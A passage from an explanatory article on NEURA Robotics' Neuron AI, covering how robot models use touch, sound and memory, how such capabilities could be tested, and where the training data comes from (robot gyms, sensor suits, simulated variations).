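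Besides sensing touch, Tactile-VLA outputs a target force along with its movements, and a conventional controller adjusts the arm to reach that force. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better control. The advantage was most obvious with fragile objects. Tactile-VLA lifted a blueberry, which was not among the training objects, without visible damage in all ten attempts, while π0 did so in none of its ten.

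### How a robot listens

Sound is useful for detecting events that are short or hidden. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) gives the examples of a click that reveals contact, a rattle that reveals what is inside a container and a beep that marks the end of a process. For clicks and rattles, engineers can attach a contact microphone to the gripper, which picks up vibrations through solid material and is much less sensitive to voices and other noise in the air. An ordinary microphone is better for beeps and the sound of welding.

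A microphone produces air-pressure or vibration readings, which are awkward for a network designed around pictures. Developers often convert the readings into a spectrogram, a picture of which pitches are present at each moment. Suppose the microphone takes 16,000 readings a second. The software cuts out a 25-millisecond slice, or 400 readings, and uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency. The next slice starts 10 milliseconds later, so each second of sound produces about 100 columns of the spectrogram.

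A shorter slice times a click more exactly but separates frequencies less finely. The software can separate frequencies that are 1/T hertz apart, where T is the slice's length in seconds. A 25-millisecond slice therefore gives steps of 40 hertz, while a 5-millisecond slice gives steps of 200 hertz, too coarse to distinguish many motor sounds. In the finished picture, a steady hum forms a horizontal band, and a click forms a thin vertical line because it contains many frequencies at once.

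An encoder can then process the spectrogram much like a photograph. This can also work for touch. Xiang and colleagues cite a case in which turning force readings into spectrograms gave better results than feeding the readings themselves into a simpler network.

The robot itself is a major source of noise. Its motors and gears vibrate whenever the arm moves, and the vibrations reach a contact microphone through the same metal as the click. Their pitch changes with the arm's speed, so a fixed filter can't remove them. Motor noise also depends on how the robot is already moving, so a network could learn to use it as a cue for continuing the current movement. The network would then appear to use sound without ever responding to a click.

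Reger told McKinsey that NEURA's data suits have acoustic sensors and that the gloves have touch sensors. But workers wear the suits, so the recordings contain clicks without the motor noise that a robot would hear. NEURA also records sound from its robots, which should help. Another remedy is to mix recorded motor noise into the workers' recordings before training.

*Audio-VLA* (2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that also takes contact sound as input. The model outperformed camera-only models in two simulators and on two real tasks. The simulators had no suitable sound, so the developers added artificial collision noises. These are probably cleaner than what a microphone would record next to a gearbox, so the real tasks are more useful evidence.

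*Listen Before Act* (2026) describes ListenVLA, a model that adds sound to Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and is trained specifically to act on what it hears. The researchers paired demonstrations in which the pictures and the robot's position matched but the sound and the correct movement differed. For each pair, the model produced two movements by flow matching from the same random starting numbers, so only the sound could account for a difference between them. The training rewarded the model for producing the right difference. The researchers tested ListenVLA on eight simulated tasks and three real ones, and also swapped the sounds to see whether the movements changed.

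Sound and touch can also reinforce each other. According to *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), Sparsh-X combines images from inside a fingertip with vibration, motion and pressure, and was better at inserting plugs and turning objects in the hand than a version with only the images. FuSe, a 2025 model that combines vision, touch and sound, relies on extra training objectives, according to *Tactile-VLA*. Such objectives encourage the network to learn from touch and sound even when it could copy most demonstrations by sight.

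### Why extra senses often go unused

Networks need that push because training favours whichever input reduces the error fastest, which in most demonstrations is the cameras. A touch sensor provides little information until the fingers reach the object, and by then the network may already have learned to predict the movement from pictures. Xiang and colleagues report that models often ignore touch if developers simply join it to the other inputs.

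*VT-WAM* (2026) looked for this effect inside a model and found that its attention stayed mostly on the pictures throughout a trial, even when the robot had to keep in contact with a vase to wipe it. When the researchers changed the training to steer attention towards touch during contact, success at wiping rose from 70% to 85%, though success at inserting a tube rose only from 50% to 55%. Other teams hide or blur the camera pictures during part of the training, which forces the network to get its information elsewhere.

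Demonstrations can also teach a model to ignore touch. People who control a robot remotely usually can't feel what it is touching, so they steer by sight, and a model can learn to copy them largely without using force readings. Tactile-VLA avoided this by recording demonstrations with a handheld gripper that let the person feel the contact. NEURA's workers in data suits can also feel what they touch, because they use their own hands.

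Touch data are also scarce. One of the larger collections, used to train a model called FTP-1, contains 3,000 hours from 21 types of touch sensor. That training helped: FTP-1 averaged 66.7% in Yang and colleagues' simulation, while FTP-π0.5, which has the same architecture but lacks the training, averaged 45.2%. Yet SimpleTouch did better than both with 50 demonstrations per task and an encoder trained on touch, so a huge collection of touch-guided movements may not be essential.

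Simulation helps less with touch than with vision. A simulator has to calculate how a soft fingertip deforms and how its sensor converts the deformation into a signal. Models that need only the shape of a contact sometimes transfer well from simulation to a real robot. Slip and friction are harder to simulate because they require much more accurate calculations. Some researchers simplify the simulated signal to contact or no contact, which transfers more reliably but is useless for judging how tightly to hold a glass.

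Sensors also differ, so a model trained with one type often works poorly with another. NEURA says Neuron AI runs on five robots with different grippers and hands. If their sensors differ too, the company needs either a separate encoder for each type or a way to convert their readings into a common form. The same would apply to the glove sensors in the data suits.

Touch sensors also wear out because, unlike cameras, they have to rub against things to work. Xiang and colleagues describe them as fragile and prone to degrade under repeated contact. A worn pad may give a different reading for the same grip, so a factory needs spare fingertips, regular calibration and perhaps a model trained on readings from old sensors as well as new ones.

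Even a working touch sensor can make a robot perform worse. *CONTACT* (2026) tested robots that take objects apart. Adding touch images to the camera images cut success from 40% to 15% on a loose plug with a lid, but raised it from 15% to 45% on a vertical clip. Replacing the touch images with a map of the forces worked better on both tasks, with 45% success on the plug and 55% on the clip. Using the touch images and the force map together brought no further improvement.

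Yu and colleagues got a similar result with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens. Adding raw force readings lowered its average from 31.0% to 14.2%. They suspect that the readings disrupted its compact set of tokens, a problem other developers could face when adding another sense to a finished model.

### Events faster than the model

Contact can begin and end between two runs of a large model. *Tactile-VLA* recorded touch 100 times a second but kept only 20 of those readings, to match the rate of its cameras. A model trained this way can learn that a plug is pressing against a socket, but the brief jolt when the plug first touches the rim may be missing from its data.

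Some developers let the large model run slowly and add a small one that reads touch more often and corrects movements as they happen. The small model has to be simple to be fast. Xiang and colleagues note that such models usually work with a few force readings or the movement of dots on a fingertip, and can't use detailed touch images. The robot's fast corrections therefore miss some of the detail in those images.

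*FAVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs its action head more often, with fresh force readings, when its backbone predicts that the contact force is about to change. Across five precise tasks, the model averaged 88.8%, 19.2 points more than the best competing model, and reduced peak forces. NEURA hasn't said whether Neuron AI works this way.

NEURA has instead emphasised reflexes in the robot's body. At the IFA trade fair in Berlin in 2026, Reger said the company was working with Qualcomm on smart limbs that sense an object slipping and tighten the grip without waiting for vision, which he called too slow (reported by TecnoAndroid). NEURA also promises that the Smart Limbs of the 4NE1 Gen 4 will make its movements more precise (Guyot, 2026, *Face à Tesla et à la Chine, ce voisin de la France*).

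NEURA has not published how the reflexes work, but Tactile-VLA offers a simple example of how a large model and a local controller can share a task. The large model sets a target force. The controller compares it with the measured force and, if the difference is big enough, moves the fingers in proportion:

change in position = K × (target force − measured force)

K is a fixed number that determines how strongly the controller reacts. If the target is 6 newtons, the sensor measures 4 and K is 0.5 millimetres per newton, the fingers close by 1 millimetre. The controller ignores small differences so that the fingers don't tremble. A slip reflex would also need to raise the target force when the sensor detects a slip.

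NEURA has given no reaction time for Smart Limbs, but illustrative numbers show the benefit of reacting locally. If a limb takes 5 milliseconds to detect a slip and 50 more to close its fingers, the object falls about 1.5 centimetres before they close. In the earlier example with π0.7, the glass could fall about 90 centimetres before the model responded. Closing the fingers takes most of the limb's 55 milliseconds, so beyond a certain point faster electronics would make little difference.

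But a reflex responds the same way whatever makes an object move. When a person takes a glass from the robot, the glass slides through its fingers as if it were slipping, and a robot that always tightened its grip would resist the person's pull. The robot can often detect from the pattern of forces when the person has a secure hold, and then let go. Some tasks, such as running the fingers along a cable, require slipping. Neuron AI would therefore need a way to signal to the limbs when to suppress the reflex.

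### How to test whether Neuron AI uses touch and sound

NEURA's laundry demonstration already includes a suitable task. The 4NE1 closes a washing machine door, which can look shut without having latched. Testers could secretly block the latch in a random half of the attempts and count how often the robot notices and tries again. They would then repeat the test with the microphone off, with the touch and force sensors off, and with all of them off. The door would have to look the same whether or not it had latched, or the robot could detect the difference using its cameras.

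Removing one sense may change nothing, even if the model uses that sense. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) points out that a model loses only the information that the missing input alone was supplying. If the robot can both hear and feel the latch, either sense may be enough, so the testers also need a round with neither. If the robot still detects the blocked latch in that round, it is getting the information from somewhere else, such as its joint angles.

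A drop in success is also ambiguous. A model that was never trained with a silent microphone might fail because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks the sound of the click. NEURA could train a second version without sound and compare the two, which is the fairest test but expensive. It could also switch off individual sensors at random during training, so that missing input is no longer unusual.

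Smart Limbs make the result harder to interpret, because their local controllers may use the same touch sensors as Neuron AI. If a robot stops a glass from slipping, the hand's local controller might have done it without Neuron AI. Testers should therefore cut off touch data to Neuron AI but not to the limbs' controllers, and then do the reverse.

They would also need more attempts than most of the experiments described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 70% at the usual statistical threshold, they would need about 93 attempts with each setup. With only 20 attempts each, the same rise would mean 14 successes instead of 10, which could easily be luck.

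The most informative version of the test would borrow the sound swap from *Listen Before Act*. The testers would switch off touch, leave the door unlatched, and feed the model a recording of the click that includes the usual motor noise. A robot that relies on sound should move on to the next step without latching the door. If it behaves the same with and without the click, the microphone isn't affecting that decision.

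## How can a robot remember what it no longer sees?

A robot is standing in front of a washing machine with an opaque door. It should start the machine if the laundry inside is dirty and unload it if the laundry is clean. The closed door looks the same in both cases, so a model that acts only on the current camera picture has to guess.

In *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence measured how often such guesses succeed. The company's π0.6 model, which has no memory, had to find an object that a person had put in one of four drawers, and it opened the right drawer 25% of the time. When it had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder, it was right 50% of the time. Random guessing would give the same success rates.

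### Object permanence, working memory and episodic memory

NEURA Robotics' launch announcement defines object permanence as the ability to remember objects that are out of sight, which people acquire in their first two years. For the laundry robot, this means acting on the knowledge that the clothes are still in the drum after the door closes.

Working memory holds only what the current step requires, usually for seconds, such as the position of a sock that the robot's arm is hiding from the camera. Episodic memory records particular events and their order, such as having loaded the machine four minutes ago. A robot could use either one to keep track of a hidden object, depending on how long the object stays hidden.

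Psychologists coined these terms, and robot developers use them loosely. *MemoryVLA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses "working memory" for the tokens that represent the current picture and instruction. These tokens contain no information about the past until the model adds some from a second store.

A memory can also be out of date. If someone empties the machine while the robot is in another room, the robot will expect laundry that is no longer there. It needs to check its memory against what its cameras show as soon as the door opens.

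### Why a robot can't simply keep everything

The obvious solution is to give the model every picture since the task began. Suppose a robot has three cameras, its encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, and it stores ten pictures a second from each camera. Over eleven minutes, or 660 seconds, that comes to

3 × 256 × 10 × 660 = 5,068,800 tokens

or about 5.1 million. These are illustrative numbers, since NEURA has published none for Neuron AI. The pictures from a single moment make up only 768 tokens.

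The amount of computation grows faster than the number of tokens because attention compares tokens with one another. Each transformer layer makes about 590,000 comparisons for 768 tokens and about 26 trillion for 5.1 million. A model can store its earlier results and compare only the newest 768 tokens with the rest, but each layer still makes 3.9 billion comparisons per cycle, and the stored results fill up the processor's memory. Torne and colleagues allow a few hundred milliseconds per cycle, and consider more than ten minutes of dense video hard to process in that time, even on modern hardware.

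Keeping the full history can work well for shorter tasks. *MemoryWAM* (2026) reports that LingBot-VA, a model that takes this approach, did well on most tasks in a simulated memory test. The paper also proposes a method that uses fewer computing resources by keeping a few important moments in full and compressing the others.

### How history can make imitation worse

With more history, a robot can also learn the wrong behavior. Suppose that in a demonstration the robot waits ten seconds for the washing machine to finish and then reaches for the door. At 50 actions per second, it stands still for 500 actions in a row. A model that receives its previous action as input could learn to repeat it, which would be correct at almost every step of the demonstration. On its own, the robot would then never reach for the door.

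Researchers call this the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion in which a model mistakes something that accompanies the right action for the reason behind it. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (Schmied, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports the problem in two groups of simulated control tasks. Any history longer than one step lowered the models' scores when it included past actions, but a longer history of observations alone raised them.

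Removing the actions may not always be enough, because a series of joint angles also shows how the arm has been moving. Torne and colleagues gave their model past joint angles as well as past pictures, and it still matched the version without memory on difficult tasks that don't require memory. They credit the variety of their training data, which included fast and slow robots, good and bad attempts, and internet videos. A developer with a small, uniform set of recordings may not get the same result.

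### Past pictures and memory banks

A robot can avoid most of the computation by keeping only some of the past pictures. Torne and colleagues' model uses a handful of pictures, spaced a second or more apart. Some layers of its image encoder compare each patch with the other patches of the same picture, and then with the patch at the same position in earlier pictures. With n patches per picture and K pictures, this takes about Kn² + nK² comparisons, whereas comparing every patch with all the patches in every picture would take n²K². For 256 patches and 18 pictures, the number falls from 21 million to 1.3 million. The encoder then discards the tokens of the old pictures, so the backbone receives no more tokens than it would without memory.

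This helps a robot learn from a mistake it has just made. When a fridge door would not open one way, the model with memory was much better at trying the other way. The model without memory tended to repeat the failed attempt. But the longest history in these experiments was 54 seconds, too short to include laundry going into the machine four minutes ago.

The memory bank in *MemoryVLA* covers longer periods by storing a limited number of entries and merging them as it fills up. For each new picture, the model produces 256 tokens of visual detail and one token that summarises the situation. It uses attention to find relevant entries in the bank, each marked with its time. A learned gate then decides how much of the old information to mix with the new:

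mixed = g × remembered + (1 − g) × current

The gate g has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in a token. The model uses the mixed tokens to choose its movements and also saves them in the bank. When the bank is full, the model averages the two neighbouring entries that are most alike.

The averaging keeps the memory at a fixed size but could erase information the robot needs. For example, pictures of a closed washing machine before and after a wash look very similar. The saved tokens also contain some history, which may keep such entries apart, but Shi and colleagues' overall scores don't measure how often this works.

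On six long tasks with real robots, MemoryVLA scored 83%, against 57% for CogACT, the best of the models without memory, and 52% for π0. These scores give credit for partly completed tasks. The gap was widest when the robot had to press buttons in order, where MemoryVLA scored 58% and CogACT 15%. A button looks almost the same before and after the robot presses it, so this task closely resembles the washing-machine problem.

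The results in simulation were less even. On five tasks from a memory benchmark called MIKASA-Robo, MemoryVLA averaged 41.2% and π0 averaged 29.4%. Most of MemoryVLA's lead came from a shell game, where it scored 88% and π0 scored 33%. Shi and colleagues write that their model came first on every task, but in their own results π0 did better at intercepting an object, with 42% to MemoryVLA's 24%.

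Shi and colleagues also found that a memory bank of 16 entries worked better than one of 4 or 64, with 71.9% success compared with 67.7% for both others. This is weak evidence that too much memory is harmful, because the difference is only four attempts out of the 96 they ran with each size, and the tasks were simple ones like putting a carrot on a plate.

### Written notes

Torne and colleagues pair their short visual memory with a running summary in words, which take up far less space than pictures. A high-level part of the model rewrites the summary as the task progresses. For example, if the summary says that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet, and the robot then picks up a bowl, the model adds that step. It also drops details that no longer matter, so three bowls of different colours become "three bowls". The summary takes up perhaps a hundred tokens, and it let the robot work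 on kitchen tasks that required up to fifteen minutes of memory.

The model did much worse when the researchers gave it a plain list of all its past instructions instead of having it rewrite the note. In the demonstrations, people usually picked up a bowl at the first attempt, so "pick up bowl" appeared once. A robot that failed three times had the instruction in its list three times, a history unlike anything in its training. With the note, the model could leave the text unchanged until the robot had the bowl.

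*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar design and reports that its robots skipped fewer steps. But notes record geometry poorly. "I tried to pick up the chopstick" does not record how many millimetres too high the gripper was, which is why Torne and colleagues kept the pictures as well. A wrong note also poses a danger that a blurred picture does not, because if the model writes that it has added the detergent when it has not, every later decision starts from that error.

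### xLSTM and the recurrent state

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, and updates it with each new input without going back to the old pictures. The best-known recurrent design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s. Hochreiter later founded NXAI, NEURA's partner for robot memory.

Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, extended the design. An LSTM cell stores a single number, while the main xLSTM cell stores a square table of numbers and updates it by the rule

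C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t v_t k_tᵀ

- C_t is the table after step t, with d rows and d columns, and C_(t−1) is the table one step earlier.
- k_t, the key, is a list of d numbers that serves as a label for the new information.
- v_t, the value, is a list of d numbers that holds the information itself.
- The raised T turns the key from a column into a row, so that v_t k_tᵀ is a d × d table containing every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key.
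- f_t, the forget gate, is a number that sets how much of the old table to keep.
- i_t, the input gate, is a number that sets how strongly to write the new information.

The network calculates the keys, values and gates from its current input, using weights learned in training. To read from the table, it produces a query q_t, another list of d numbers, and multiplies the table by it. It then divides the result by the larger of |n_tᵀ q_t| and 1, where n_t is a running sum of the keys, weighted by the same gates. Finally, an output gate scales the result.

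Suppose a table with d = 2 is empty, and the network stores the value (5, 2), meaning "loaded", under the key (1, 0), meaning "washing machine", with i = 1. The query (1, 0) now returns (5, 2). Next the network stores (3, 1) under the key (0, 1), meaning "basket", with f = 0.9 and i = 1. The query for the washing machine now returns (4.5, 1.8), which is 90% of the original value. Storing the basket entry doesn't otherwise change the result, because the two keys are at right angles to each other.

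Fading is a serious problem over several minutes. Ten updates a second add up to 2,400 in four minutes. If f is 0.999 at each update, only 9% of the original value remains after that time, and if f is 0.9999, 79% remains. xLSTM can compensate by giving an important event a very large weight when first storing it, because its input gate can exceed 1, unlike the old LSTM's.

The table also has limited capacity because only d keys can be completely different from one another, and beyond that the stored values start to mix. But its size stays the same whether the robot has been working for a second or a day. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the size of the state as d² + d numbers per layer. With d = 1,024 and two bytes per number, that is 2.1 megabytes per layer.

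### What the Large Recurrent Action Model showed

Schmied and colleagues, several of whom worked at NXAI, tested whether xLSTM could control robots. They trained models on 432 simulated tasks, including video games and robot-arm tasks, using 894 million recorded steps. They compared xLSTM with a transformer and with Mamba, another recurrent design, at four sizes from 16 million to 206 million parameters.

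The recurrent models scored higher than the transformer at every size. At the largest size, xLSTM did best in three of the six groups of tasks and about as well as the other models in the other three. The researchers also measured speed on an Atari game with long episodes, using a data-centre processor. As they lengthened the history towards 25,600 steps, the transformer slowed down and eventually ran out of memory, while xLSTM took the same time per step regardless of the history's length.

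This is good evidence that xLSTM is fast, but weaker evidence that it gives a robot a useful memory. In the main comparison, the models trained on histories of only 50 steps, or five seconds at ten steps a second. The simulated robots received readings such as positions instead of camera images, so the experiments barely tested object permanence. The largest model had about 1/24 as many parameters as π0.7. None of the models controlled a real robot, which the researchers acknowledge. They also note that transformers are better when a task requires exact recall, for example of a particular location.

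NXAI has since scaled its technology up to a language model with seven billion parameters, described in *xLSTM 7B* (2025). Size alone therefore need not be an obstacle, but training such a network to move a robot is a separate problem.

### How well robots remember today

Ordinary robot benchmarks are poor tests of memory. *RMBench* (2026) points out that some tests with long tasks keep all the necessary information in view, so a model without memory can pass them. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, MemoryVLA scored 96.5% and π0 94.2%, even though the gap between them on the button task was large.

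For *RoboMME* (2026), Dai, Fu and colleagues designed 16 simulated tasks in which identical pictures can require different actions. They added several kinds of memory to the same model, π0.5, and tested each version on 50 episodes per task, repeated over nine runs. The table gives the overall success rates and the results for three tasks. In the hidden-cube task, the robot watches a video in which containers cover some cubes, and must then uncover the cube of a given colour. In the harder version, the containers also change places.

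| Model | All 16 tasks | Hidden cube | Hidden cube, containers swapped | Copying a traced pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without memory | 17.9% | 20.4% | 18.7% | 2.9% |
| Best recurrent state | 22.4% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Written steps with positions | 32.7% | 88.7% | 30.7% | 6.7% |
| MemER: selected pictures and written steps | 42.4% | 81.3% | 38.0% | 16.7% |
| Evenly spaced past pictures | 44.5% | 32.7% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
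| Written steps supplied by the simulator | 84.1% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| People | 90.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 84.0% |

The best model overall was poor at the task closest to NEURA's definition of object permanence. Evenly spaced pictures helped the robot copy a movement but rarely helped it find a hidden cube, while the reverse was true of written steps. Once the containers moved, every model that had to rely on its own memory found the cube in fewer than half of its attempts. A customer told that a robot "has memory" therefore still needs to know what it can remember.

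When the simulator supplied the correct next step and its position, the success rate rose from 32.7% to 84.1%. This suggests that π0.5 could carry out most of the tasks if it knew what to do, and that the main difficulty is working out the next step from what has already happened. The comparison with people is less direct because they chose each step from a list and a perfect controller carried it out, so they could not fail by dropping a cube.

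The version with written steps needed about three times as much computation as π0.5, and MemER nearly five times as much, because both run an additional vision-language model. The evenly spaced pictures added little computation. Dai and colleagues then tried three of the models on real robots, with ten attempts at each of four tasks. The model without memory succeeded in 4 of its 40 attempts, the one with written steps in 19 and the one with past pictures in 25.

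The recurrent models did badly, but this may not apply to NEURA's work with NXAI, because Dai and colleagues did not test xLSTM. They added a few recurrent layers to a finished model, and suspect that this made the training unstable. They suggest that recurrence would work better if developers built it more deeply into the model and tailored the pretraining more to it.

A later result supports them. *MemBodied* (2026) gives a VLA a recurrent memory that stores associations, the same general idea as xLSTM's keys and values. On five tasks from *RMBench*, it averaged 50.0% success, compared with 38.4% for a model that used a compressed history. On three real-robot tasks, the memory raised average success from 3.3% to 26.7%, though the robot still failed in almost three-quarters of its attempts.

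Researchers are also making the tests more realistic. According to *KeyMemVLA* (2026), an extension of *RoboMME* inserts unrelated sessions into the robot's history. A household robot would face the same difficulty if it had to set the table between loading and emptying the washing machine.

### What NEURA has said about its memory

NEURA says it adapted Neuron AI's architecture to add memory and trains the model on dedicated datasets that make use of it. The company hasn't said which design it chose, how many minutes the memory covers or whether anything remains after the robot is switched off. Any of the four designs, or a combination, would fit its description.

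The dedicated datasets are a sensible choice. If the current picture is enough to predict the next movement in nearly every recording, the network may not learn to use its memory, just as it may ignore touch. NEURA would need many recordings in which the same view leads to different actions depending on what happened earlier. *Mem4Act* (2026) handles the problem differently. It first trains the memory to retain information about the past, then trains it together with the robot's movements.

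It also matters when NEURA added memory during training. Torne and colleagues found that a model used its memory noticeably better when it trained with memory from an early stage, on a wide range of data, than when memory was added only in the final stage. NEURA's wording could describe either approach.

NEURA announced its partnership with NXAI within three weeks of the launch. Industriemagazin's *NEURA Robotics und NXAI*, published on 3 November 2026, says the partners are developing working memory and episodic memory. NXAI is contributing xLSTM, and NEURA is contributing its robots, sensors and software platform. LINK Magazine reported that the companies want robots to keep track of completed steps in a process and use past experience when making new decisions. The magazine gave no delivery date.

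The memory in the version of Neuron AI that NEURA launched in October probably doesn't use the joint technology, because NEURA described that memory as already working and the NXAI project as still to be developed. The launched version could still use xLSTM, since the code is public and NEURA could have used it without a partnership. The project suggests that NEURA sees room for improvement, though the existing memory isn't necessarily poor, since companies often start work on a replacement while the current version still works.

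It is also unclear whether the new memory will become part of Neuron AI. LINK Magazine reported that NXAI's own model will be available on the Neuraverse, where customers can adapt it to their processes and test it on suitable robots, so it could be a separate product alongside Neuron AI. If NEURA puts xLSTM inside Neuron AI, the experience of Dai and colleagues suggests that it may have to retrain much of the model. Customers who have fine-tuned the October version might then have to repeat some of their work.

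## What is Neuron AI trained on, and can one model run five robots?

Neuron AI can learn to use touch, sound and memory only from recordings that contain them, and such recordings are rare. Language models train on text that people wrote for other purposes, but there is no similar archive of how hard to press when folding a box. Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Physical Intelligence's recordings for its robot model π0 came to about 903 million time steps, roughly 17,000 times fewer. The units aren't equivalent, since a time step includes several pictures and a token is only part of a word. But neighbouring time steps look almost the same, so the recordings contain less variety than the number of time steps suggests.

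Internet video fills little of the gap. Clips of robot arms doing specific tasks are hard to find, and researchers don't yet know how reliably they can work out movements from video, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026). There are also few robots to record. Inc. Russia cites an industry estimate that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025, and that many buyers wanted them to produce training data.

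In its launch announcement, NEURA Robotics (2026) named three sources of data for Neuron AI: robots at work, simulated variations and people in sensor suits. The company also has data partnerships with industrial companies, including the suppliers Schaeffler and Bosch.

### Recordings from real robots

NEURA says its robots record vision, touch, force, sound and movement in sync while performing tasks in the NEURA Gyms and in real workplaces. The company doesn't explain how it processes the recordings.

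Suppose a trainer remotely controls a robot for one minute as it folds a cardboard box. The computer stores the pictures, sensor readings and motor commands, with their times. Software then picks a moment, say 12 seconds in. The input is the instruction "fold the box" and everything the robot sensed up to that moment, and the correct answer is the next 50 commands. Starting one command later gives another example. At 50 commands a second, the minute contains 3,000 commands and yields 2,951 overlapping examples, most of them nearly identical.

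The recordings have to be synchronized for this to work. If the microphone's recording runs a tenth of a second late, a click appears after the trainer has stopped pushing. The model would then learn that clicks come after a push ends, and couldn't use them to decide when to stop.

Real recordings contain the friction, sensor noise and motor hum that the robot will encounter at work. They are hard to collect in large quantities, because an hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and often an hour of a person's. They also tend to come from only a few places.

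In *π0.5*, a 2025 paper on the model of that name, Physical Intelligence tested how much the number of training locations matters. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from different numbers of homes, then had two-armed robots on wheels tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes the robots had never entered. Performance rose with the number of homes, and at about 100 it came close to that of a model trained on recordings from the test homes themselves.

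This result is encouraging for anyone who can record in 100 different places, but less so for a company that records mainly in large halls. How much it matters to NEURA depends on the customer. A robot that does laundry in people's homes needs training data from many places, while one that fills bottles at the same bench every day needs thorough training on that bench.

### The Gyms in Munich and Aachen

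The TUM RoboGym has 48 training cells, each reproducing a workplace. El Español's *El gimnasio de los robots* (2026) lists tasks such as stacking boxes, picking parts out of a container and handling delicate objects. Customers have also brought in their own tasks, including filling bottles and loading wooden components, according to dpa's *«Fitnessstudio» für Roboter am Münchner Flughafen eröffnet*.

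People do much of the teaching. Ilina (2026) writes in *Gamer, Handwerker, Ingenieure* that people train the robots by showing them tasks, by remote control and in simulation, and that a new occupation is emerging from this work.

NEURA's second German site, at RWTH Aachen University, will be larger. NEURA Robotics' *New NEURA Gym with RWTH Aachen* gives its opening date as the end of 2026. RWTH Aachen University's *A Milestone for Physical AI* describes a stronger focus on research, with about 20 of the university's institutes taking part.

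| | TUM RoboGym, Munich | NEURA Gym RWTH Aachen |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 2,300 square metres | About 3,000 square metres |
| Cost | About €17 million over three years, €11 million of it from NEURA | Not published |
| Robots | About 100 at first | Not published |
| Main work | Industrial tasks and moving materials within factories and warehouses | Taking products apart for recycling, healthcare, and robots that work with people, including people with disabilities |
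| Status | Open since 22 October 2026 | Due to open by the end of 2026 |

The Munich hall opened with about 100 robots, including both humanoids and service robots, far fewer than the partners had planned. Before construction finished, Süddeutsche Zeitung's *TU München baut Trainingslager für Roboter* reported that up to 400 robots would train there, about 100 of them humanoid.

El Español reports that the robots will train around the clock. If one robot in each of the 48 cells made usable recordings for a third of the day, together they would produce 384 hours a day, or about 140,000 hours a year. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on roughly 10,000 hours. Over three years at that rate, the €17 million investment would come to about €40 per recorded hour. Inc. Russia says the investment excludes staff costs, and at German wages, one trainer per robot would roughly double the cost of each hour.

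These assumptions are generous, because trainers have to put the objects back after every attempt and robots break down. NEURA has not published the hall's actual output. Some of the recordings may never reach Neuron AI's shared training data. Customers rent the cells for at least a year to train robots they have bought, and NEURA says they can keep the resulting skills private. The hall could therefore be in use all day and still add little to the next version of the model.

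Demand seems high. Reger said that more than 2,600 companies had applied to take part in one of the centres, El Español reported. That is too many for 48 cells, and NEURA plans many more. One Gym already operates in Hangzhou, China. Reports differ on the total number of sites. *NEURA Robotics establishes NEURA Gym RWTH Aachen to train physical AI* (Demaitre, 2026) gives ten, half of which NEURA expected to have running by the end of 2026. El Español and Inc. Russia describe five sites by that date and ten more in development.

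NEURA's industrial partners can also train robots outside its halls. Schaeffler has its own hall in Erlangen, where it trains AEON, a humanoid from the technology company Hexagon.

### Simulated variations

NEURA says that its "Data Amplifier" and simulation software expand the training data with variations of tasks and environments. It hasn't explained how the Data Amplifier works. MimicGen, a published system from researchers at Nvidia and the University of Texas at Austin, shows one way to generate such variations.

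MimicGen starts with a person's demonstration in a simulator and cuts it into parts, each of which involves one object. It then moves the object and shifts the gripper's path to match:

new gripper position = new object position + R × (old gripper position − old object position)

R is the rotation that takes the object from its old direction to its new one. Suppose a box was at (40, 0) on a table, measured in centimetres, and the gripper took hold of it at (40, 10). In the variation, the box is at (60, 20) and has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The gripper was 10 centimetres from the box along the second axis, so after the rotation it has to be 10 centimetres away along the negative first axis, at (50, 20). The software does this for every point on the path, runs the whole movement in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. It can also change the lighting, colours and camera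 angle. The result is cut into inputs and correct answers in the same way as a real recording.

In 2023, MimicGen turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. But each copy uses the same strategy as the original. If the person always grasped the box from the side, a robot trained on the copies will too, wherever the box is.

Simulated recordings also help real robots. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues compared models trained on a mixture of simulated and real recordings with models trained only on the real ones. They tested the models on a robot arm and a humanoid. Adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones.

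Adding more simulated data eventually stops helping. In 2025, Adam Wei and colleagues trained many versions of a model on a single task, in which a robot pushes an object across a table to a target position, using different amounts of real and simulated data. Performance improved with more simulated data up to a plateau, and adding real data raised that plateau. They also found that for tasks like pushing, accurate physics may matter more than realistic images.

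That last finding is awkward for a model built around touch, because friction and slip are hard to simulate. Reger told McKinsey that training only in simulation is impossible, and NEURA cites the real world's unpredictability as a reason for building the Gyms.

Sound is even harder to simulate than friction. A simulator can calculate that two parts collided, but the noise depends on their material, their thickness and whatever they are attached to. The simplest solution is to leave the sound out, but Neuron AI could then learn to act without using its microphone. If the Data Amplifier made nine silent variations of every real recording, 90% of the training examples would contain no sound. NEURA could counter this by using the real recordings more often during training, or by adding recorded sounds to the simulated collisions. It hasn't said whether its simulated examples include touch or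 sound.

The Data Amplifier is therefore probably most useful for teaching Neuron AI to cope with new positions, objects and lighting. Training data for the extra senses NEURA advertises must come mainly from the other two sources.

### People in sensor suits

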